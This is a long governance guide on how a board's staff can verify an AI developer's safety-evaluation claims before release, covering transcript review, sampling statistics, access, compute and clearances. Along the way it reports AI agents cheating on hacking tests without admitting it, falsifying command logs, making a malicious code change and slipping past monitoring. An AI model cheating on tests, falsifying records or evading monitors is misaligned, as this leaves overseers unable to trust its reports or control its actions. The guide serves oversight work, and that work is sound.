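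### Day 3: fix the checkpoint and the settings

A model's name does not identify which version was tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and then received a newer checkpoint with the same name. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack on an industrial network that the older one had failed to complete. A board that used the April result to approve the newer checkpoint for release would have relied on evidence about a different version.

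The analysts should record a hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. They should also record the test settings. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists the details needed to interpret a test of an AI agent, including the scoring rules, the limit on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), the tools, the prompts, and whether anyone told the model it was being evaluated. If an AI model graded the answers, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends also reporting that model's version and prompt.

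Deciding when to start is difficult because the final checkpoint may arrive only days before the release, while a nearly finished one is available earlier. It makes sense for the analysts to do most of the work on the earlier checkpoint and keep two days to repeat the most important tests on the final one. If management cannot say which checkpoint produced a number in the directors' paper, the analysts should treat that number as unconfirmed until somebody can.

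### Days 4 to 8: re-score the transcripts

Two analysts who spend 15 minutes on each transcript could together read about 300 in five days. That estimate is generous, since many test transcripts would fill dozens of printed pages. Software would have to search the rest, and the analysts would check what it finds.

The staff needs two separate samples of transcripts. A random sample shows how often something happens. A targeted sample is better for finding faults, and Dubois and colleagues suggest where to look: runs that hit a token limit, scores close to the threshold, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The analysts must not combine the two samples, because transcripts chosen for likely faults can't show how common faults are overall.

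The staff should grade each transcript before they see the company's grade. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, did this with a test of AI customer-service agents for an airline. The researchers looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and that the more capable agents failed relatively often, which suggests a fault in the task. They gave AI graders the full record without the original result, then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

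Low scores can also come from agents that don't properly attempt the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from its own tests. AISI found that several agents frequently gave up on hard tasks, with about 30% of their messages suggesting that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half their turns, despite instructions to use one every turn. An analyst who sees this has to decide whether it is a real weakness of the model or something a better prompt would fix.

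Searching transcripts for keywords is not enough. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some of a model's refusals of a hacking task but missed clear refusals that used other words. Two analysts should also independently grade the same few dozen transcripts. If they often disagree, their grading rules are too vague, and reading more transcripts won't help.

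### How many transcripts are enough

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of transcripts, the probability that none of *n* independent transcripts contains it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| True rate | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Chance of seeing a case in 300 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | almost 100% |
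| 1 in 100 | 299 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3% |

Common misbehaviour is easy to find. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates from AISI's hacking tests that range from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Even at the lower rate, analysts who read 37 transcripts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If a company reports no cheating in several hundred similar runs, the analysts should suspect that its detection method missed cases before they credit the model with good behaviour.

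Rare misbehaviour is much harder to rule out, and it can still matter. If 3,000 transcripts contain no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles ten million sessions a day would misbehave in 10,000 of them, assuming real use resembles the tests.

The formula also assumes that the transcripts are independent, but they often aren't, because developers tend to run the same tasks many times. Suppose one task in a thousand triggers a behaviour every time and the others never do. If 3,000 transcripts come from 100 tasks run 30 times each, there are only 100 separate chances to find the behaviour, and the probability of seeing it falls from 95% to just under 10%. Running more tasks, with fewer runs of each, is usually better for finding rare behaviours. Runs are also less independent when agents exchange messages during a test, as OpenAI's did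 before the Hugging Face attack.

If the analysts or their software miss half the cases, they need about 6,000 transcripts instead of 3,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000. They can estimate how many they miss by adding known cases to the transcripts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the precision of this estimate depends on the number of known cases, not the total number of transcripts. If they find 18 of 20 known cases, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

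Checking more transcripts doesn't help if the search misses a whole kind of case. AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought, and did not reliably report it when asked. Software that looks for admissions of cheating would miss those cases whether it searched 3,000 transcripts or 30,000. For rare and serious behaviour, Kirgis and colleagues advise setting up the search to miss as little as possible, because people can check the few false alarms by hand.

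### Days 4 to 11: re-run the tests that matter most

While some analysts read transcripts, others start the re-runs. They should first repeat a few runs with the company's own settings to confirm that their equipment works, then change the computing budget, the harness and the prompts one at a time. If they change everything at once and the score rises, they won't be able to tell the directors which change raised it.

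The computing budget needs particular attention because a low limit can understate what a model can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run. For a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI uses a limit of only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates their abilities. A developer may have an equally good reason for a low limit, but the directors need to know how the model performs without it. If the score is still rising at the largest budget available to the staff, the memo should call the result a lower bound on the model's ability.

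They also need enough runs. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and the newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten in May. Ten runs each are too few to show that the success rate doubled.

The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 26% to 88% for six in ten. The ranges overlap heavily, and a direct comparison (Fisher's exact test) shows that equally capable checkpoints would still differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, including its success on the industrial network. But with this attack alone, AISI would have needed 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint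 for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval makes small samples look more informative than they are. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using it when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. If a model fails all ten runs, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0% for its success rate, as if ten failures proved that it could never succeed. The exact method gives 0% to 31%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer two other methods because the exact interval tends to be too wide, but for a release decision an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

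The number of runs needed depends on what the directors want to know. If management claims that a model cannot do something, one genuine success refutes the claim. Measuring how reliably the model succeeds takes many more runs. Zero successes in ten is weak support for "cannot", since a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time. Recording partial progress can provide more information from each run. In April, Mythos Preview usually failed but completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

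The staff can save some computing with the method in *Knowing When to Stop*, which keeps testing only the items whose results remain uncertain. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten rounds of each, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* offers it as a free tool. The method would help less with a single long attack, where every run is needed to find a rare success.

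Re-running a hacking test can cause harm. In 2026 an agent in one of AISI's evaluations proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A board staff would also need someone watching each test as it runs and the same ability to stop it.

If the staff gets a lower score than management did, the directors should use management's score, since it shows what the model can do.

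### Days 6 to 12: add tests the developer has not seen

New tests can show whether a model's score comes partly from contamination or from tuning on similar questions. ISED's post recommends that evaluators keep some test material private to check for contamination. A board staff could do the same inside a company, as long as it writes the tests before the review begins and doesn't share them with the teams that train models.

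Suppose a model that should refuse dangerous requests handles 80 of the company's 100 examples correctly, but only 24 of 40 new ones. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The new examples might be harder, so the analysts can run both sets on an older model that the company didn't tune on these examples. If the older model's score drops by a similar amount on the new examples, difficulty is the likely explanation. If only the newer model's score drops, the company's result probably overstates how well the safeguards work.

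With so little time, the staff has to choose between writing new versions of an existing test and writing a test for a danger nobody has examined. New versions are quicker to write and easier to interpret. Testing for a new danger is worth the effort when the ranking on day 2 identified a serious risk about which there was no evidence. Sometimes the analysts can measure something new without running another test. Kirgis and colleagues used the existing airline transcripts to count how often a persistent customer talked an agent into breaking company policy. That rate differed by a factor of about four between two models with roughly equal scores.

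Each private test loses some of its value once the staff uses it, because the company's computers record the questions. The staff should assume the developer has seen every test already run, and replace those tests before the next release.

### Days 9 to 12: interview the test team, including dissenters

Interviews work better after the analysts have read transcripts and re-run some tests, because they can then ask about particular results. They should talk to the people who ran the tests, whoever wrote the summary for directors, anyone who objected to it, and, if possible, someone who recently left the team.

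The staff should choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without managers present. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers to speak with METR and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR completed only one interview. Volunteers may be unusually satisfied or unusually unhappy, and a board staff with a right to request interviews wouldn't have to depend on them.

The analysts should ask several people the same simple questions, such as which result surprised them, what they wanted to test but couldn't, and which sentence in the summary they would change. They should interview each person separately, before that person has seen management's written answers. If everyone uses the same phrases, or nobody can remember a disagreement, someone may have coached them.

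Interviewing a dissenter can lead the analysts to evidence they can check, such as a transcript, a cancelled test or an earlier draft. The interview alone doesn't show whether the dissenter is right. METR also asked whether any employee had made a formal complaint related to the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no such complaints about sabotage risks. A board's staff could ask to see the complaint records.

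### Days 13 to 15: write the memo

The memo should fit on one page, because directors may read nothing else. The staff should use it to report how well the evidence supports each of management's claims, and leave the decision about releasing the model to the directors.

Management should see the draft and correct factual errors, but not edit the conclusions. If it disagrees, the memo can include its reply. The staff should keep every version, and the directors should ask why if the wording softens between drafts without new evidence. Criticism can soften for a good reason. METR's count of problems fell from 17 minor and six significant ones in an earlier version to nine minor and three significant ones in the final version, partly because Anthropic had fixed the report.

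This specimen uses the invented claims about Model X:

In a memo to the board's safety committee on the proposed release of Model X, the board staff says its tests do not support management's claim that the model is below the company's threshold for severe cyber risk. Management reported that the model failed in all ten attempts to take over an undefended network (claim 1). With ten times the computing budget, it succeeded in two of ten (95% interval: 3% to 56%), without cheating, and its performance was still improving at the largest budget. Management replied that real networks have defenders and the test network had none. The staff agrees, but has seen no evidence of how much difference this makes. The staff confirmed that the model refuses requests for harmful code (claim 5) by re-scoring 200 of management's 2,000 results, chosen at random, and agreeing with 197 grades. It also confirmed,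 with limits, that the model does not conceal its actions (claim 2). It found no case in 3,000 transcripts, which makes a rate above 1 in 900 unlikely after allowing for missed cases, but the transcripts cover only 150 tasks, and the model could conceal its actions more often on others. The staff could not check the claim that the model gives novices no significant help in the laboratory (claim 4), because the only trial used models more than a year old and a new one would take months. To test whether monitoring would catch misbehaviour (claim 3), the staff asked to stage 20 incidents. The head of security refused because this could disrupt live monitoring, and has not answered an offer to use a copy of the software, so the claim depends on management's word. The memo gives directors a choice between delaying the release and requiring the safeguards that company policy sets for models above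 the threshold. The staff thinks it 70% likely that outside testers will repeat the network attack within 60 days of release.

The memo separates "could not check" from "requests refused" because the directors can overrule a refusal. They can order the head of security to provide a copy of the monitoring software, but they can't get a laboratory trial done by next week. If a memo combined the two, management could pass off a refusal as a scientific limitation.

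### After release

On release day, the staff compares the released model's hash with the one it recorded. If they differ, the memo describes a different model from the one released, and the directors need to know that day. The staff should repeat the comparison whenever the company updates the model, and rerun the critical tests if the update could have changed their results.

The board staff should also check what the company publishes. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) promised another review if the public version changed in ways that materially affected its opinions, and it made a similar promise about a later report on the risks of automated research. A board staff could promise its directors a new memo on the same terms, for example if the system card leaves out a warning that management had accepted.

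After about 30 days, the analysts would check whether management had met any conditions the directors set. After 90 days, they would compare the memo with reported incidents, outside research and their own predictions. METR recommended that Anthropic record incidents more thoroughly and make more predictions about model performance in advance. The same practices would help directors judge their own staff. If outsiders find a serious problem with a claim the memo listed as confirmed, the analysts should go back to the transcripts to find out whether their sample missed the problem or they had read a transcript that contained it.

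## Getting access to models, compute and records

The board has to settle the staff's access before a review begins. If an analyst is due to start re-scoring transcripts on day 4 of a fifteen-day check but doesn't get her account until day 9, the check loses a third of its time. Deeper checks require more access, and the deepest involve the things a developer guards most closely.

### What each depth of check requires

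In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. White-box access gives a tester the whole model, to inspect its internal calculations and fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples).

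The public interface of a released model gives a tester the least access. Refusals and filters can hide what the model can do, and rate limits, which cap how much a user can send in a given time, may keep her from running enough attempts for a statistically significant result. The model is also already on sale when this testing happens. Before release, a developer can provide a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, with the filters switched off. If the tester can also read the raw chain of thought, she has a better chance of telling whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it declined to try.

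No developer has published an access list for a board staff, so the entries below are estimates.

| Depth of check | Minimum access | Access that would help further |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Full evaluation reports, the unredacted safety case, incident reports | Earlier drafts, and the people who wrote them |
| Re-scoring transcripts | All transcripts with raw chain of thought, the questions, the reference answers and the grading rules | Monitoring records, to show whether transcripts are complete |
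| Re-running tests | The checkpoint due for release, a version without refusals or filters, the harness, reserved compute | Next-token probabilities, fine-tuning |
| Designing new tests | The same as for re-running tests, plus private storage for the new tests | Fine-tuning, model internals |
| Investigating training | Earlier checkpoints, training environments, samples of training data, reward settings | Model internals, internal messages, interviews with researchers |

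Some kinds of deeper access would save testers work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a tester who can see next-token probabilities doesn't have to ask the same question many times to find out how often the model answers correctly. This works well for short questions but helps little in testing an attack that takes thousands of steps.

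Earlier checkpoints matter because a model may show signs of deception halfway through training and none at the end, either because the behaviour has gone or the model has stopped writing it down. Charnock and colleagues, in their September paper on embedded assessments, note that checkpoints are fairly easy to provide. A developer can offer them through the same kind of interface as a finished model, and the tests can run during training. Training environments are more sensitive, but mainly in bulk, so a random sample would reveal much less. If a developer refuses to share even a sample, the staff could write tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints. This would be a weak substitute, because management would see the tests and report the results.

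In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access and comprehensive information when a model has a step-change in capability or when a decision to deploy depends on the results. Every check by a board staff would meet the second condition. But a small staff couldn't use that much access in three weeks, so for most releases the right to deeper access whenever an important claim depends on it would be enough.

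### Infrastructure, personnel and documentation

An analyst with access only to the model can't see how the company uses or monitors it. The September paper describes three ways an assessor working inside a developer can gather this evidence.

The infrastructure channel lets an analyst directly use internal systems, such as monitoring software, test environments and training environments. She can try to get a harmful action past the monitor instead of reading a report on how many it catches. In its 2026 pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity bypass monitoring, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's systems. Tests on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. The developer can label the analysts' activity so that its security team can filter out the alerts. This might have satisfied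 the head of security in the Model X example.

Board staff could learn from the developer's employees through interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and internal messages. Employees know things that nobody has written down, including where the safeguards are weak. But they may become more guarded around an assessor, or move sensitive discussions to a channel she can't read. Internal messages are hard to share selectively because they mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated business plans. A request for two weeks of messages about one evaluation is easier to justify than a request for all messages.

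Documents are usually the easiest form of access to get, and they help an analyst decide which systems to test and whom to interview. But a document can be accurate and still mislead her. Although OpenAI reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. An analyst could not have told from the percentage whether the unmonitored activity was dangerous, so she would have needed a list of what was exempt.

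Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors have the same access to models, compute and records as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers where that is the better comparison. They also propose that the developer grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it give the assessor that reason.

Under a parity rule, the board's staff can see whatever the company's own risk team can see. Directors can apply this rule without technical knowledge. If management says a set of transcripts is too sensitive for the board's analyst, a director can ask whether the risk team reads them. But parity should be the minimum, because management also decides what the risk team can see. If nobody on that team can inspect the reward settings, parity won't let the board's staff inspect them either, and those settings may be what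 the staff needs to check.

### Why compute is a separate constraint

A board staff with permission to run every test could still lack the chips to run many of them. Models run on expensive chips that the company also needs for customers, research and training. Frontier developers don't appear to have published how they allocate chips to safety checks. Presumably the executives responsible for products and research set the quotas, so a board staff without its own allocation would have to ask them for one.

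Agentic tests, in which a model works through a long task with tools, use far more compute than question-and-answer tests. At each step, the model may process everything it has already read and written. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript and the model rereads it all, then after *n* steps it has processed about 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. That is roughly 5 million tokens after 100 steps and 80 million after 400, so four times as many steps require about 16 times as many tokens. Developers can reduce the compute needed by reusing earlier calculations or compressing the transcript, but long tasks still require a lot of it.

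Timing adds to the conflict. The chips that serve customers run models already on sale, so testing an unreleased checkpoint requires setting chips aside. The staff would want them in the last few weeks before a launch, when the product team is preparing to serve the new model to millions of people.

Suppose management gives the staff 200 million tokens a day. (The quota is invented, but 100 million tokens per run is the limit AISI used for Claude Mythos Preview.)

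| Planned re-run | Total tokens | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs of 10 million tokens | 100 million | 0.5 |
| 10 runs of 100 million tokens | 1 billion | 5 |
| 50 runs of 100 million tokens on each of two checkpoints | 10 billion | 50 |

The eight days set aside for re-runs would be enough for the second plan but not the third, which is roughly what it would take to tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one. Even the second plan might fail if the product team can take back the quota during a busy week.

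Reading transcripts also uses compute when AI tools do the first pass. METR and Redwood's analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries from the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 of API credits.

A staff with access but no reserved compute could read everything and re-score a sample, but it could only suspect weak elicitation. If it told directors that the model probably needed more compute to succeed, management could reply that there was no evidence of this and, truthfully, that it had never refused the staff access to anything. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the nonpublic information that auditors should be able to examine. A board staff should at least know how much compute management's test team received, so that directors can compare it with what the staff received.

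### What a director's right to information covers

Directors have a legal right to company information, which may give board staff an advantage over outside evaluators. That right is strong for documents but much less useful for testing a model.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law, a director may examine a corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company thinks the purpose is improper, it normally has to prove that.

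A dispute over some dental practices in Florida shows how a director's right to inspect company records works. Jose Mellado, a dentist, was a director of a holding company alongside directors chosen by a private equity firm. Two of those directors formed a restructuring committee without telling him, and he received the papers for a proposed share issue at 9:48 p.m. the night before the vote. He later demanded thirteen categories of records. In *Mellado v. ACPDO Parent Inc* (David, 2023), a magistrate of Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed that a director with a proper purpose has "virtually unfettered" inspection rights, at least equal to those of the rest of the board, and that management can't "pick and choose" what each director receives. The magistrate recommended that Mellado get minutes, committee papers, financial records and the materials from monthly operations meetings.

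But David rejected his requests for almost two years of emails between directors, officers and others. A director has to identify specific records connected to a proper purpose, and these requests looked more like a search for evidence to use in his other disputes.

On that reasoning, a director at an AI developer should be able to get the full evaluation report behind a briefing. Transcripts are plausibly company records too, though asking for those from one named test would be safer than asking for all of them. A right to examine records doesn't obviously include a right to run a model, use the company's chips or question its engineers. The law would therefore help with reading documents and probably with re-scoring transcripts, but do little for the deeper checks.

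The staff also probably could not use the right themselves. Delaware lets a stockholder inspect records "in person or by attorney or other agent", according to an article on the legal site JD Supra, but the clause on directors, as David quotes it, mentions only the director. The company in Mellado's case objected that his attorney had sent the demand, but it did not argue this at trial, and David did not decide the point. A director could probably ask an analyst to help her understand records she had obtained, but the staff should not rely on being able to demand them.

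At OpenAI, the SSC belongs to the Foundation, but the records belong to the corporation. In *King v. DAG*, described in another JD Supra article, the court decided that a man whom the stockholders had removed from the board was no longer a "director" with inspection rights. Christiano attends the corporation's board only as an observer, so he probably has no right under section 220(d) to inspect its records, although an SSC member who is also a director of the corporation would. The Foundation could send agents to inspect them as a stockholder, but Delaware Litigation, a legal blog, reports that recent amendments define what stockholders may demand. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, which expressly covers models, tools and employees, is a better basis for a board staff's access.

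Even where the right applies, management can narrow it in practice, and delay alone may be enough. Mellado made his demand on 21 July 2023, and David ruled four months later, on 21 November. A developer could be selling a model long before a court decided whether a director should have seen its test results.

Management can also attach conditions. Mellado's company offered him some of the records if he signed a confidentiality agreement on its terms and promised not to use them in litigation without its consent. LexBlog reports that a Delaware court had already said, in *Schnatter v. Papa John's*, that directors should not have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get records. A company can still ask for one, and a director who disputes it loses more time.

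The format of the records can hinder the board's analysts just as much. Management might supply transcripts without the chain of thought, or in a viewer that shows one transcript at a time and has no search function. Security rules are the hardest obstacle to challenge because many are justified and few directors can tell which ones are. Under the parity standard, if the company's evaluation team works with searchable transcripts on an ordinary company laptop, management needs a good reason to give the board's analysts something worse.

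The staff's advantage over outside evaluators comes from the board's authority. A majority of the board can order the chief executive to give the staff accounts and reserve compute for them, and can replace a chief executive who refuses. A single director may have to go to court to enforce an inspection right, so the advantage disappears if most directors won't risk a conflict with management over access.

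### What developers and testers each need to keep secret

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gets the model without paying to train it. A model's design is also valuable. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned a new method could save a lot of money.

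Charnock and colleagues warn in their January paper that even testers with limited access can use next-token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. A helpful-only model could assist an attacker, and anyone who studies the filters can learn how to get around them. Training data may contain personal information that the company can't legally share. Developers may also worry that records of an assessment will later be used as evidence against them. For example, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

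Some of these concerns are weaker for a board staff than for outsiders, because its analysts would be employees and the material would stay inside the company. Other employees already have access to these secrets and may be free to join a competitor. Theft would still be a risk, because attackers often get into organisations with stolen login details, and an analyst who could see every team's work would be an attractive target. That is a reason to give analysts access for a particular review and remove it afterwards, but not to deny them access that management's own testers have.

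Developers are not the only ones with something to hide. Bucknall and colleagues argue that testers also need privacy, and that existing arrangements mostly neglect it. In their notation, *P*<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. *P*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> is what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when the second pair overlaps as well:

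*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

In a hacking test, for example, the evaluator needs a model without safeguards, which the developer wants to protect. The developer wants to know what the model will be asked to do, but the evaluator has to keep the questions out of the developer's training data. OpenAI's o3 model took only the semi-private version of the ARC-AGI test, partly because any questions sent through a company's interface pass through its computers. Even without the questions, a developer that knows the scoring method can train a model to score well.

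A board staff would struggle every day to keep its tests secret from the company, because the tests would run on the company's own machines. Bucknall and colleagues discuss technical solutions, including special hardware that would run a test on a model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues consider such tools still too inefficient for large computations. For now, the staff would have to rely on ordinary access controls. The company could store the staff's prompts and transcripts separately, exclude them from training data, and record everyone who opens them. These controls should prevent accidental contamination, but they would not stop managers who were determined to look, since management also runs the computers.

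Privacy can also conflict with safety. Someone has to watch a hacking test as it runs, and that person learns what is in it. As a compromise, the security team could see only network connections and automatic alerts until something goes wrong, and then open the full transcript and stop the run.

### An arrangement that could work

The staff could work on company-managed computers in a locked room at the developer's offices. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank similarly provide a secure room and read-only access to their systems. In American patent cases, opposing experts may examine source code on the owner's secured computers without taking copies away. The staff would use the checkpoints through an internal interface that lets them run, fine-tune and inspect a model but not download its weights. The interface should show the hash of the checkpoint it is serving.

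They would also need access to the original logs, which should be read-only so that analysts can't change a record by mistake. If the test team exports transcripts on request, it chooses the sample, even if unintentionally. The logs should include network and system records that the model being tested can't alter. METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. They also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques to falsify the record of their commands. Even with the original logs, analysts couldn't recover activity that the system never recorded.

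The board should reserve a daily compute quota for running the checkpoint due for release, from the start of the review until the memo is finished. The quota should be set by a calculation like the one above, based on the number and length of the runs needed to check the most important claims. Management shouldn't be able to reduce it without the board committee's agreement. Other teams could use whatever the analysts leave idle, as long as the analysts can take it back at once.

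The staff should record every request that management refuses, restricts or leaves unanswered for more than two working days. Each entry should give the date, the claim the staff wanted to check, the person who refused, the reason, any alternative offered, and whether management's own risk team has the same access. The committee's chair should see important refusals immediately, while there is still time to overrule them, and the directors should receive the full record with the memo. Requiring a claim for each request also protects management from overly broad requests, because an analyst who asks for every message in the company would have to explain which part of the release decision depends on them.

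## Handling security clearances and dangerous information

A board can order management to give the staff access to the company's systems, but it can't order the government to share classified information. An analyst who wants to check a test that uses such information needs a security clearance, which takes months to get and depends on people outside the company. Few of a developer's own tests require a clearance.

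### Which tests involve classified material

The US government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. Most of what a developer keeps secret, such as model weights and training methods, is not classified. A confidentiality agreement and good access controls are enough to protect it.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. A tester who asks a model how to design a warhead has to know whether the answer is right, and the right answer is classified. An uncleared analyst could count how often the model refuses, but she couldn't tell whether a confident answer describes a working design, and no one who knew could legally tell her.

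In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues accept that some biology tests need classified data, for example on existing engineered pathogens, but warn against overestimating how many do. Testers need no secret material to measure how well a model advises on laboratory methods or works out why an experiment failed.

The entries below are judgements, and an agency could classify a particular test for its own reasons.

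| Test | Usual requirement | What an uncleared analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment evaluations | Company confidentiality | Everything |
| Hacking tests on practice networks | Company confidentiality | Everything |
| Hacking tests that use government methods or copy defence systems | Clearance | Which checkpoint the testers received |
| Written biology and laboratory troubleshooting | Company confidentiality, with few readers | Everything, with a biologist's help |
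| Biology tests that use classified pathogen data | Clearance | Which checkpoint the testers received |
| Nuclear weapon design | Clearance and access to nuclear data | Refusals and filters |

### How the United States clears people and companies

An analyst's employer has to request a clearance for her. The government then investigates her background and decides whether she is eligible, a stage called adjudication. According to the March 2026 minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security, 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably.

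The company also needs a facility clearance. The Defense Security Service's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018) defines this as a determination that a company is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. A sponsor must show that the company has a real need for access. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a jobs site, lists the lack of an obvious need among the main reasons for rejection. A board's wish to check its own management might not count as a need, so the staff would probably have to rely on a classified contract or testing agreement that the company already has.

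Even then, an analyst may see a document only if she has a "need to know", meaning that whoever controls it agrees she needs it for authorised work. This could be the hardest condition to meet. An agency might be willing to test a model for the company but see no reason to show the company's board its test questions.

*§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires three officials to hold a clearance at the same level as the facility's: the senior management official, the facility security officer and the official in charge of countering insider threats. The senior management official, usually the chief executive, appoints the other two. Directors who can influence the company's management also go on the list of key personnel, but the government may let the company exclude them from classified information. The board then formally affirms that an excluded director will not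 have access and "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's classified contracts.

These rules keep secrets from people who don't need them, but they can leave a board knowing less than the executive it oversees. The senior management official must stay fully informed about classified operations, while the directors may have voted to exclude themselves. The wording may also make it hard to exclude members of a safety committee, because a director who can halt a model's release could disrupt a classified contract that uses the model. The government might therefore refuse to exclude her and require a clearance.

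OpenAI has a further complication because its safety committee sits outside the corporation. The Defense Security Service's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2021) includes a standard resolution for excluding a parent organisation. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has used something similar. If it has, the Foundation's analysts would have no access to classified tests, whatever the company promised California's Attorney General.

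Nuclear data has separate rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances, known as Q and L, for this material. Even a cleared facility needs specific authorisation to receive nuclear weapon design information, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires a contractor to verify that authorisation before sending it.

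The government has long held that private work can produce Restricted Data, just as its own work can. An analyst who wrote her own warhead questions and got good answers from a model might therefore create a document that she is not allowed to possess. For this reason, a board's staff shouldn't write any tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs most background investigations. ClearanceJobs reports the latest averages that DCSA gave NISPPAC for contractors' first clearances, probably at the meeting on 2 September 2026:

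| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

At that average, an analyst who applied for a Top Secret clearance in early October 2026 would get it in early June 2027. The company could release several models in that time.

Government-wide figures are lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts the full process at 148 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, and 85 days for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret. The targets are 75 and 40 days. But these figures cover only January to March, leave out the slowest 10% of cases and include government employees as well as contractors. GAO, Congress's watchdog, has also found official data on clearance times too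 unreliable for proper oversight. A board should plan for at least eight months.

It can save most of that time by hiring people who already hold a clearance. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that the defence department takes about two days to accept an existing clearance. But few people are likely to have both a current clearance and the skill to re-run a frontier model's tests.

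If the company has no facility clearance, nobody can give the board a reliable date for getting one. DCSA declines to estimate a date on its website, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*. In a plan published in June, DCSA (2026) set a target of vetting 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their papers. Accrediting secure rooms can take longer than clearing people. At the March meeting, contractors' representatives told NISPPAC that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. They also described a pilot programme that lets small contractors do classified work on another provider's systems, which might suit a small staff.

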